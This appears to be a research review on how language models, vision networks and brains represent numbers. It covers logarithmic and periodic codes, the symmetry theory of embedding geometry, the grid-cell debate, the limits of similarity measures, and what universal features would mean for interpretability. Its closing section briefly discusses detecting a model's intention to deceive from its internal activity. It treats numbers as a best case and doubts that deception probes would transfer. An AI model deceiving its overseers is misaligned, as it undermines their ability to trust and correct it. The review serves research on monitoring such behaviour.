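The rule also predicts that the threshold would grow as s^0.773, not in proportion to s as Weber's law holds. An observer that can barely tell 10 from 12 could then tell 1,000 from about 1,070, while under Weber's law the second number would have to be 1,200. The Weber fractions that Cacioli estimated from the models' answers are too uncertain to test this.

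Cacioli tested whether precision falls as numbers grow. It did in 31 of 33 layers in Llama, but it did not fall reliably in Mistral or Qwen. These results are hard to interpret because Cacioli measured precision as one divided by the distance between neighbouring test numbers. A greater distance should make two numbers easier to tell apart, so this measure seems backwards.

Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, because the study did not change the distribution of numbers. For a direct test, researchers could select training documents so that all numbers up to 1,000 were equally common, while keeping each number in realistic contexts. Efficient coding predicts that the scale would then be linear. If it stayed logarithmic, something other than frequency would have to explain the compression.

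### Why the months form a circle

Efficient coding assumes the order of the numbers and predicts only their spacing. Frequency alone doesn't seem to create that order. When Cacioli matched the 26 test numbers with 26 equally common nouns, the distances between the nouns in the models correlated with differences in meaning (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) but hardly with differences in frequency (0.04 to 0.17).

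*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, derives the order from which words occur together. Let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of two words, and P_ij how often they occur near each other. The theory uses a measure that is approximately

M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j)).

This measure is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Methods such as word2vec learn an embedding for each word, so that multiplying the matching coordinates of two words and adding the results gives approximately this value.

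How often two months occur together, for example, depends mainly on how far apart they are. January and February occur together about as often as November and December. In a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the start.

The main patterns in such a table are waves. Consider a wave that goes through k cycles a year, so its value for month m is cos(30° · k · m). Multiplying the table by the wave gives each month a weighted sum of the wave's values at all the months. The month d places earlier and the month d places later have the same weight, and their values add up to

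cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ) = 2 · cos φ · cos θ,

where θ is the wave's angle at the current month and φ = 30° · k · d. Since cos φ is the same for every month, the result is the original wave multiplied by a constant. This constant is the wave's strength in the table. A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same strength.

Suppose the link is 64 between a month and itself and halves with each month of separation, down to 1 for months half a year apart. The waves then have these strengths:

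| Cycles per year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 127 | 63 | 39 | 27 | 23 | 21 |

The strongest waves become the main dimensions of the embedding. For months, these are the cosine and sine with one cycle a year, which place month m at the coordinates cos(30° · m) and sin(30° · m). The months therefore lie on a circle, with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart. The waves with two cycles a year bend the circle into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringle.

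Real text comes close to this ideal. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) examined 17 million words of Wikipedia. The distance between two months explained 87 per cent of the variation in the links between them, and neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle.

### From months to years and numbers

Years and numbers do not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues show that if the links weaken exponentially with distance, the embeddings still consist of sines and cosines, but the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. When the links reach far along the line, the slowest wave covers about half a cycle and rises steadily from one end to the other. The next wave rises and falls once, so the two together form an arch. Faster waves add ripples, giving a winding curve like the one Gurnee and colleagues found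 for character counts.

The theory also explains why linear probes can work on such curves. A probe can add up the waves to get a nearly straight line, and the line gets straighter as the probe uses more waves.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curve for the years 1700 to 2020, both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The Wikipedia curve has kinks around the two world wars. The theory should fail there, because so many articles discuss those years that the links between years no longer depend only on their distance in time.

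The theory's main tests covered months, years and US states rather than plain numbers. For numbers, the result would depend on how the distance between them is measured. If only the difference between two numbers mattered, 10 and 20 would be as closely linked as 110 and 120, and the theory would not produce a compressed scale. If the ratio mattered instead, 10 and 20 would be as closely linked as 100 and 200, and the waves would follow log n. The formulas would then hold only approximately, because whole numbers are not evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Researchers could test whether the difference or the ratio matters by comparing how often such pairs occur together in text.

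Dividing by P_i · P_j removes the effect of how common each number is. Under the symmetry theory, a logarithmic scale could therefore arise without the uneven frequencies that efficient coding requires. Selecting documents so that all numbers are equally common would help distinguish between the two explanations, provided the selection left the links between numbers intact.

### Removing the links between months

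The circle does not depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues describe a test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice, they left the text unchanged and set the links between months in the table to the level expected by chance. They then calculated new embeddings from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the embeddings nearly reproduced the links that the researchers had removed. (They left out May when looking for the circle, because "may" is also a common verb.)

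The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the whole vocabulary contains traces of the seasons. The embeddings had only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they kept broad patterns like this one and lost some details. With enough dimensions, they could in theory have reproduced the altered table exactly, and the circle would have disappeared. In a smaller test with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, the circle reappeared. It did not reappear when the seasonal words were replaced with "one" to "seventeen", which have little to do with the seasons.

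A network might learn some of the order of numbers from the words that appear with them. Words such as "aged", "per cent" and "pages" each go with numbers in a typical range, so a network could learn which numbers are similar in size even if it never saw those numbers together.

The proofs apply to simple word embeddings, not to full language models, which also adjust their representations to the context. In Gemma, for example, the word "May" on its own distorted the circle, but the distortion faded in later layers when the prompt made clear that the word meant the month. The agreement with Gemma suggests that simple statistics still strongly influence language models, although the theory does not show whether the models use the resulting shapes.

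### Beyond circles and lines

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. Mathematicians describe a symmetry by its group, the set of changes that leave something the same. For the months, each change moves every month along by the same number of places. Storan and colleagues prove that if a group leaves the links between words unchanged, the embeddings consist of entries from the group's basic matrices. For the months, these entries are the familiar waves.

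The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The links between chords stay roughly the same when all the notes move up or down by the same amount, or when the chords are turned upside down, which swaps major and minor. Together, these two symmetries explained 82 per cent of the variation in the links. The embeddings matched the predicted shape with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

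They also studied stars and other objects in the sky, where the relevant changes are rotations of a sphere. The predicted patterns, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, appeared in five of the seven language models they examined. Embeddings from four astronomy books matched the objects' true positions less closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, but the books contained only 131,000 tokens.

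Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that small networks use the same kind of matrices to combine rearrangements. Those networks had to carry out the group's operation to solve their task. In the examples from Storan and colleagues, the symmetry is already in the text or music, so similar shapes can arise without the network performing that operation.

### Where base ten comes in

Quantity alone gives no reason for a code to have periods of 2, 5 and 10. Seventeen dots have no special connection with 27 dots, and a smooth frequency curve such as 1/s has no peaks at regular intervals. Real frequencies are less smooth because people favour round numbers such as 20 and 50, and an efficient code could represent those numbers more precisely than their neighbours. But this would not by itself place 17 near 27, and it would leave the preference for round numbers unexplained.

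The symmetry theory can produce a periodic code if numbers 10 apart have stronger links than numbers 9 or 11 apart, because this would strengthen the wave with period 10. But people probably list 20, 30 and 40 together more often than 23, 33 and 43, so the links would depend on the numbers themselves as well as the distance between them. This breaks the symmetry that the theory assumes.

The way a model splits numerals also affects how it represents them. Gemma 2 2B processes each digit separately, and its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. Distance in time cannot explain this, because 1735 is much closer to 1740 than to 1835.

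When a tokenizer gives each number up to 999 its own token, base ten can influence a number's embedding only through how people use numbers. People prefer round numbers, and the endings of English ordinals depend on the last digit, as in 21st, 31st and 41st. Such cues could help explain how Fu and colleagues' network learned something about last digits even when it had access to only one number at a time.

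For the symmetry theory to explain a circle with period 10, the ten last digits must be distinguishable, and numbers ending in 9 and 0 must also be as closely linked as numbers ending in 3 and 4. Researchers could test this by measuring how closely numbers are linked in a large body of text and grouping the results by last digit. If the links wrapped around from 9 to 0, ordinary language would be enough to produce the circle. Otherwise, the circle would need another source, such as the arithmetic in the training text.

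## How close is the match between networks and brains?

Brains, vision networks and language models all contain units that respond selectively to number. This similarity may be weaker than it appears, because the choice of test affects which units researchers find, and units with similar tuning can have different functions.

### Number units in 17 language models

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest search for such units, in the study of 17 language models mentioned in the previous section. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activity of its feedforward units at the numeral.

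Every model had units whose activity closely followed the number. A large model has hundreds of thousands of units, so the activity of a few will correlate with 40 numbers by chance. The researchers therefore picked each model's best unit using some of the data and tested it on the rest. In that test, the unit's activity correlated with number at 0.68 to 0.98, depending on the model.

When the researchers ranked units by how well a straight line fitted the responses, all the top units were monotonic, because this method misses units that peak in the middle. When they ranked units by the fit of a parabola instead, up to 43 per cent of the top 30 were peaked. They also tested whether peaked units had similar tuning curves for digits ("17") and for words ("seventeen"):

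| Family | Models | Peaked units in the top 30 | Digit–word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

The second method is also biased, because it can count units that never fall as peaked. It classifies a unit as peaked if a parabola explains at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line does and has its highest point between 5 and 36. A unit whose response rises as the number goes from 1 to 10 and then stays level would easily meet these criteria, with an apparent peak at about 26. Some of the "peaked" units may therefore be strongly compressed monotonic ones. Both methods would also miss periodic units. A unit with a period of 10 has four peaks between 1 and 40, and neither a line nor a single parabola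 fits that pattern.

In the Llama, Mistral and Phi models, the peaked units had higher digit–word correlations (0.59 to 0.70) than randomly chosen units (0.30 to 0.51), so they do more than detect a particular digit token. But the margin was modest in one of the Mistral models, and in most Qwen models the correlations were no higher than those of random units in the other families. The Qwen models had not gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, while most of the others had. This can't fully explain the difference, because one of the Phi models had not been instruction-tuned either.

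Even a perfect correlation would only show a link between two kinds of symbol. "17" and "seventeen" appear in similar sentences, so a model can learn to associate them without connecting either to a set of 17 things. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that non-symbolic stimuli would be a better test.

The number experiments also included no interventions. In another part of the study, the researchers artificially raised the activity of single units that were highly selective for a concept, such as Paris. This degraded the model's output instead of making it mention the concept, so a unit's selectivity doesn't guarantee that it controls what the model does.

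### The dispute over grid cells

Researchers have argued for years about a similar comparison involving grid cells. In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, reported that grid-like units emerged in networks trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If this task alone produced grid cells in a network, it could also explain why brains have them. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like activity even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

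In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to do so with an error below 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough score for six-fold symmetry to count.

Whether the networks developed grids depended mainly on how their output had to represent position. Grids did not develop when the output was coordinates, or when it was the activity of simulated place cells that each fired in one round patch of the arena. Grids did develop when each patch also had a ring of inhibition around it. Such a ring makes waves of one length especially useful for producing the output, and three of these waves running in directions 60 degrees apart add up to a triangular lattice.

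The researchers' settings determined much of the outcome. The width of the patches set the spacing of the grid. Almost every network with a grid had only one spacing, while a rat's brain has several. With a slightly different formula for the ring, only one of 1,086 runs produced equally good grids, and two runs with the same settings but different random starts did not.

*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for the other side. It also criticizes the 2018 results, noting that Cueva and Wei's grids were square and that Banino's units scored no higher than smoothed random noise. But it reports a consistent pattern across three very different networks. Broad output patches without a ring led to square grids, adding the ring led to irregular ones, and also preventing negative activity led to triangular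 ones. One of the three networks did not do path integration, which suggests that the form of the output matters more than the task.

The two sides therefore agree that the inhibitory ring matters, but disagree about how reliably it produces grids and whether it is realistic. Sorscher and colleagues also wrote a reply, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answer in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They report that the reply included new code that produced grids without the ring. They found that these grids were square and depended on a training technique that randomly switches off half the units. When fewer units were switched off, the grids disappeared, but the network tracked its position equally well. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) concludes that grid cells in brains probably have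 a different origin from those in trained networks.

In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) are more favourable to the idea that the task matters. They point out that sensitivity to settings does not rule this out, since the brain could use the right ones. They consider it a bigger problem that nobody has observed place cells with the inhibitory ring. They also argue that path integration lines up the grids of different units, as in the brain. Networks that only have to encode position can develop triangular grids, but these are rotated relative to one another. Some later models produce several grid spacings without having them built in, but only two approaches have done this, and one of them is Dorrell's own.

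According to Dorrell and Whittington, two teams found that standard trained networks can track their position without their grid units. Other units, whose activity forms stripes across the arena, do the tracking. In mice, by contrast, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration. The same tuning can therefore be central to a calculation in one system and a by-product in another.

The first objection applies less to number codes in language models, because nobody chose the models' training targets to produce a helix. The second applies to them as much as to grid cells. The evidence is strongest for the periodic codes, because researchers have altered the models' sums by changing these codes. Most of the peaked units in vision networks and language models lack comparable evidence.

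### What similarity measures miss

Two systems can also get a perfect similarity score while having different tuning curves. Suppose two small networks respond to the numbers 2, 4 and 8 as follows:

| | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network A, unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B, unit 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Network B, unit 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

In networks A and B, the activity patterns for 2 and 4 are a distance of 1 apart, as are those for 4 and 8, while those for 2 and 8 are 1.41 apart. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only these distances, so it finds a perfect match. But both of A's units are monotonic, while one of B's units peaks at 4. The distances match because B's activity is A's activity rotated by 45 degrees. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that tuning curves determine the distances,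 but different tuning curves can produce the same distances.

This difference affects how a later unit could detect the number 4. In B, it could read the second unit directly, but in A it would have to subtract the first unit's activity from the second's. If each network lost its second unit, A could also no longer distinguish 2 from 4, whereas B could still distinguish all three numbers.

RSA can also fail to distinguish features that vary together in the test material. If all the dots in a set of pictures are the same size, their total area is proportional to their number. A system that represents the logarithm of area will then have exactly the same pattern of distances as one that represents the logarithm of number. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note that RSA has led to contradictory findings,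 particularly in comparisons between primate vision and artificial networks.

Another common method is to predict brain recordings from a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. It would also find a perfect match between A and B. Its results depend partly on how varied the network's activity is, because a network with many independent patterns gives the regression more patterns to combine. Schaeffer and colleagues cite data from mouse navigation, monkey vision and human hearing. In all three, predictions improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions in the network's activity. A high score may therefore reflect variety rather than a shared mechanism.

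The link between internal activity and behaviour is also loose. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The first layer, W₁, turns the input into internal activity, and the second, W₂, turns this activity into the output. For any matrix Q that has an inverse,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so the internal activity can change a great deal while the output stays the same. To illustrate this, they arranged one network's internal activity in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network did. They managed something similar in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, which kept all its answers on the training images.

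Two networks with identical internal activity can also use it to produce different outputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that very similar representations guarantee similar function, which is compatible with this if "function" means what could be read out from the activity, rather than what the network actually outputs. Identical activity supports the same possible readouts, but a network may use only one of them.

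Similarity between networks and brains can still be informative. Braun and colleagues prove that in their simple networks, the solutions least affected by noise in the weights all have the same pattern of distances, which depends only on the training data. Robustness to noise in the input does not have this effect. Brains must cope with unreliable connections, and training methods that keep weights small may favour similar solutions in artificial networks. A match between brains and networks could therefore reflect a shared need for robustness, even if they compute their answers differently.

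Using several measures helps, but they often conflict, according to *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025). *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that standard measures cannot distinguish two networks that share the same circuits from two that only produce the same overall results. Interventions, such as removing a unit from one of the networks, can reveal such differences.

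### Comparing the codes

The table summarizes the evidence for each code. "Absent" means that researchers have not found the code, not that they have ruled it out.

| Code | Brains | Vision networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | compression shown, exact logarithm suggested | compression shown, exact logarithm suggested | compression shown, exact logarithm suggested, with jumps where numerals gain a digit |
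| Peaked | shown in monkeys, crows and people | shown, but few units respond to number alone | shown, but the share of units is uncertain |
| Monotonic | shown in monkeys and pigeons | shown | shown |
| Periodic | absent for number, shown for location | absent | shown, including by interventions |
| Main input tested | dots | dots | numerals |

The agreement on peaked and monotonic units is the least informative, because almost any system that represents an ordered quantity smoothly will have some units that rise, some that fall and some that peak. Compression is a more demanding test, since a system could easily have represented numbers at equal intervals, but many different processes can produce it.

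The last row is a serious problem for comparing brains with language models, because dots and numerals have partly separate codes even within the human brain. Researchers could avoid this by using vision-language models, which can receive both. They could select units that respond most strongly to the numeral 7 and test whether those units also respond most strongly to seven dots, with the usual controls for area and density. Diester and Nieder did much the same with monkeys. If the units do respond to both, changing their activity should affect the model's answers about numerals and about dots.

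Tuning curves in animals and language models can also look alike for different reasons. In *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, two monkeys matching small sets of dots had an average Weber fraction of 0.36, and two crows had one of 0.49. Their broad tuning curves come from noisy perception, which left them uncertain how many dots they saw. A language model that receives "17" as a token gets an exact number, so it has no such uncertainty. If one of its units also responds to 16 and 18, the cause must be something else. Perhaps the model generalizes across these numbers because people use them in similar ways, which makes what it learns about one useful for the others.

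Networks can see the same objects and still develop different kinds of number knowledge. In Shangguan and colleagues' experiment, the counting robot's network learned the numbers roughly in order. It was nearly always right about a number it had learned and nearly always wrong about one it had not, much as young children learning exact number first master "one", then "two", then "three". The networks that received only images of the same objects were partly right about all the numbers from early on, which is closer to an animal's approximate sense of number.

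### Models that learn from human text

Crows and monkeys have similar number neurons, though neither species can have learned its code from the other. Language models, however, learn from people, so their resemblance to us is not independent evidence that different systems arrive at the same code.

Human perception can affect the training text. A person who sees a flock of 47 birds will probably write "about 50". People may also mention small numbers more often both because small sets are more common and because people perceive them more precisely. A model trained on such text could develop a compressed scale even if nothing in its own design favoured one. The number frequencies that Cacioli measured in web documents therefore reflect human writing directly and the quantities in the world only indirectly.

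People choose what to photograph and how to label it, so the same problem affects some vision networks, though less severely. Networks with random weights avoid this influence. The language model trained only on artificial sequences is more independent than the other language models, but its ratio effect does not establish that it had a compressed code.

Periodic codes are the clearest difference between language models and brains, but their periods still depend on a human choice, the base used for writing numbers.

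Researchers could separate the influence of human perception from that of the world and the network by training a model on text generated from a simulated world. A program would place objects in scenes and describe them with exact counts, so the text would contain no human estimates or preferences for round numbers. The program could also make all numbers equally common, which would be cleaner than selecting human documents to do so. Researchers could then add human-like rounding and errors to the counts to measure how much of the human code a model picks up from them.

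## What would universal number codes mean for interpretability?

Interpretability researchers try to find testable explanations of what happens inside neural networks. Most of their explanations come from detailed work on one or a few models, which developers keep replacing with new ones. If separately trained networks learn the same things, discoveries about one model will also help researchers understand the next. Number codes are a good test case because researchers have looked for them in many models.

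### Features, geometry and algorithms

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features or the same algorithms. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. The researchers had found units that respond to curves in four image-recognition networks with different designs, but they called their evidence "anecdotal". They also warned that units in two networks can respond to nearly the same pictures for different reasons. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would both respond to most photos of dogs.

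Networks can be alike in several ways, and each would let researchers reuse something different:

| What networks share | Example: the last digit of a number | What researchers could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Each network has activity that identifies the last digit | A list of things to look for |
| Geometry | Each arranges the ten digits in the same circle, with 9 next to 0 | A probe, after rotating one network's activity to match the other's |
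| Algorithm | Each adds the digits by the same steps | Explanations of errors and ways to correct them |

Networks with the same geometry need not share an algorithm. The clock and pizza methods, for instance, both add numbers on a circle.

Olah and colleagues write that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table" of features. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time. There could also be a middle case, in which only some lessons transfer between models.

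### Are models converging on reality?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind what we perceive.

In their main test, they gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They then checked whether each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was larger for language models that were better at predicting text. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

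The overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the best-matching models shared about 1.6 of their 10 neighbours on average. This is still far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with 10 neighbours and 1,024 pairs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Many similarity measures give higher scores when models have more dimensions, even for unrelated data. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which gives more pairs of layers to compare and makes the best pair more likely to match by chance. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions and repeated the whole analysis. The correction lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall geometry and the models' language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for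 the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local relationships. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the comparison behind this conclusion confuses scale with distance. They joined each model's items into the shortest possible tree and compared which pairs the trees linked. This measure covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. Agreement still increased with model ability after the correction. When they also required the distances to match, the trend flattened, both for the trees and for near neighbours.

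If one model places the numbers 1 to 10 on a linear scale and another places them on a logarithmic scale, the shortest tree connecting the numbers joins each one to the next in both models, so the trees are identical. But the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 9 to 10 in the first model, and 6.6 times as long in the second. Matching trees therefore wouldn't show whether either model's scale is compressed.

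Gröger's correction also raises a question about the close match Štefánik and colleagues found between models' number embeddings, because representational similarity analysis (RSA) is one of the measures that give higher scores to models with more dimensions. But the number embeddings also matched better than those of random word pieces from the same models, and dimensionality cannot explain that difference.

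Even if models converge, it may be unclear what they converge on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content, or researchers risk mistaking chance correlations for real representation. In the case of number codes, language models converge closely on the periods 2, 5 and 10, but these periods reflect how people write numbers rather than anything about quantities themselves. A shared order from small to large is closer to what Huh and colleagues have in mind, because images and text both contain information about that order.

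### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Universality would let researchers study a small open model in place of a large one that they cannot afford to run or whose weights they cannot see. This works well for the last digit, which Fu and colleagues could read almost perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But the residue mod 7 was clearly readable only in the largest of the eight models they compared, so someone who studied only the smaller ones would have missed it.

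Small models can also have a structure that a larger relative lacks, such as the regular number embeddings of the smaller OLMo 2 models.

Methods may also need new settings for each model. Wu and colleagues tried to push language models' activity towards concepts such as Paris. They counted a success only if the push favoured the intended concept over a similar one, a push towards the similar concept did the reverse, and random pushes did neither. When they used the same relative strength and depth in five Qwen3 models, the success rate varied erratically between 25 and 88 per cent. When they chose the layer and strength for each model by testing other concepts, it ranged from 71 to 100 per cent. The two ranges are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that a method can work across models even if each model needs different settings.

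### Probes across layers and kinds of text

Štefánik and colleagues tested how widely a single number probe can work. Their probe represents numbers as a combination of waves and learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave. They trained it on text such as recipes, medical codes, legal documents and maths problems, then tested it on numbers it had not seen. In most layers of six models, it identified more than 90 per cent of them exactly.

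Probes trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B worked well on most other layers, except the first and last. In all six models, probes trained on every layer but one were nearly perfect on the missing layer when it was in the middle of the network. This consistency is useful, but it is weak evidence for universality, because Štefánik and colleagues attribute it mainly to the models' residual connections. They also trained a separate probe for each model, so the test does not show that a probe trained on one model works on another.

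The type of text mattered more than the layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial sums, but probes trained on sums did not work well on natural text. Many earlier studies of number codes used only short artificial prompts, so their findings may not fully apply to ordinary use.

A specialized probe can also find information that a general one misses. When a number spanned several tokens, the wave probe could read the previous token's part of the number from the last token with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates a model's activity into predicted tokens, could recover number tokens from at most two steps back, and succeeded only half the time.

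### Correcting a faulty embedding

Kadlčík and colleagues used a similar probe to repair a model. The probe decoded only four numbers incorrectly in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999). Keeping the probe fixed, the researchers adjusted the embeddings of these numbers to fit the pattern it uses. The error rate in additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent, but in multiplications it fell only from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent.

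The repair helped, but most errors remained. A useful control would be to adjust four correctly read embeddings by the same amount, to check whether the improvement comes from restoring the pattern.

Kadlčík and colleagues also counted how many of the model's errors involved a number that the probe misread. For addition, the share was 4.6 per cent. The inputs ran from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number among them, and it should appear in only about 0.4 per cent of the sums. The model therefore made errors with 4 far more often than one would expect by chance. For subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 could all appear, in about 0.6 per cent of problems, but they were involved in only 0.4 per cent of the errors. An embedding that the probe misreads therefore doesn't always cause mistakes.

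Štefánik and colleagues intervened later in the calculation. When a model was going to give a wrong answer, they mixed its activity with an artificial pattern that their probe decoded as the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors. The method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it isn't a practical repair. But the result suggests that the models use the pattern the probe detects, since a pattern designed only to produce the right probe reading changed their answers. The evidence would be stronger in earlier layers, because close to the output such a pattern might simply make the token for the correct answer more likely.

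### Building the code in by hand

Learned number embeddings can help a new network. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pretrained ones, but that giving them only the pretrained number embeddings fixed this.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) then designed a periodic code themselves, called Fourier Number Embedding (*FoNE*). It turns a whole number into a single token and uses one circle for each digit. For example, 417 has position 7 on a circle with period 10, 17 on one with period 100, and 417 on one with period 1,000. The network also produces a point on a circle for each digit of its answer, and a decoder picks the nearest digit.

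They trained networks from scratch with different ways of representing numbers:

| Representation | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| One token per digit | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.2's usual tokens | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% |

FoNE also needed only 6,400 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, while the other two representations needed 409,600.

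When the researchers gave the circles a period of 5 instead of 10, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.5 per cent, because the network could no longer tell digits such as 2 and 7 apart. Using periods of 2 and 5 alongside 10 made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that language models learn these extra periods because they make the code more robust.

The circles may not be the main reason for FoNE's high accuracy. A version that stored 567 as the values 5, 6 and 7 still reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on decimal addition. It needed 100 passes through the training data, whereas FoNE exceeded that accuracy after six, so the circles seem to mostly speed up learning.

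*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues that FoNE is unsuitable as a general number encoding. Adding numbers represented on circles only requires rotations, but multiplying them has no equally simple form, which may be why FoNE was less accurate at multiplication.

Olah and colleagues recommend rebuilding a circuit by hand to test whether researchers understand it. FoNE builds the number representation by hand but leaves the network to learn the calculation. It shows that a periodic code is useful for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that pretrained models use their own codes in the same way.

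### Checks before calling a feature universal

A feature can be readable without affecting what a model does, and networks with the same Fourier peaks can differ in whether a probe can read the residues. Finding a similar pattern in several models is therefore only a start. The controls that Wu and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues, and Olah and colleagues recommend suggest a longer sequence:

1. Define the feature, and decide which models the claim covers.
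2. Test whether a probe can read it from new examples better than chance. If the analysis picks the best layer or unit, the chance estimate must include that choice.
3. Rule out other features that usually occur with it.
4. Repeat the test in ordinary text.
5. Change the feature and check that behaviour changes as predicted. Equally strong random changes should not have the same effect.
6. Repeat the tests in models with different designs and training data, and report the exceptions.
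7. To claim a shared algorithm, trace how each model gets from the feature to its answer.

Suppose the claim is that language models represent a number's last digit on a circle with a period of 10:

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Scores above 98 in all eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed | Passed |
| More than a written digit | A probe trained on numerals identified up to 69% of number words in Llama 3 8B | Partly passed |
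| A circle, not ten separate labels | In GPT-J, a helix fitted to numbers in the right order could replace real activity, but one fitted to a random order could not | Passed in one model |
| Ordinary text | Štefánik and colleagues could usually read the whole number, including its last digit | Passed in six models |
| Effect on behaviour | Interventions changed sums in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama | Passed in a few models |
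| Different designs | Readable in Mamba, but not in an LSTM without residual connections | Passed with exceptions |
| Shared algorithm | Researchers have not found the step that combines the angles | Not established |

A circular probe can succeed even if the network doesn't represent numbers as a circle. If a network stores ten well-separated labels in a space with many dimensions, a linear probe can usually find a two-dimensional projection in which they form a circle, in any order the researcher chooses. The GPT-J result is better evidence because the probe worked only with the labels in the correct order.

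The sixth check is also harder than it looks, because nearly all the pretrained models were trained on similar text that uses decimal numbers. The networks trained on base-15 addition did not learn this feature.

Olah and colleagues suggest an even more demanding test, in which researchers first discover a feature in artificial networks and then look for it and find it in biological ones. A periodic number code would be a good candidate, though nobody has yet found one in brains.

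### From numbers to deception

People concerned about AI safety want to detect more abstract things in a model's activity, such as an intention to deceive. Success with numbers is only weak evidence that this is possible, because number is close to a best case for detection.

Researchers know the structure of numbers in advance. Every integer has a last digit and a fixed place in an order, and the best probes work because their designers knew to look for waves. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this knowledge. But nobody knows what shape a representation of deception should have, or whether different models would share one.

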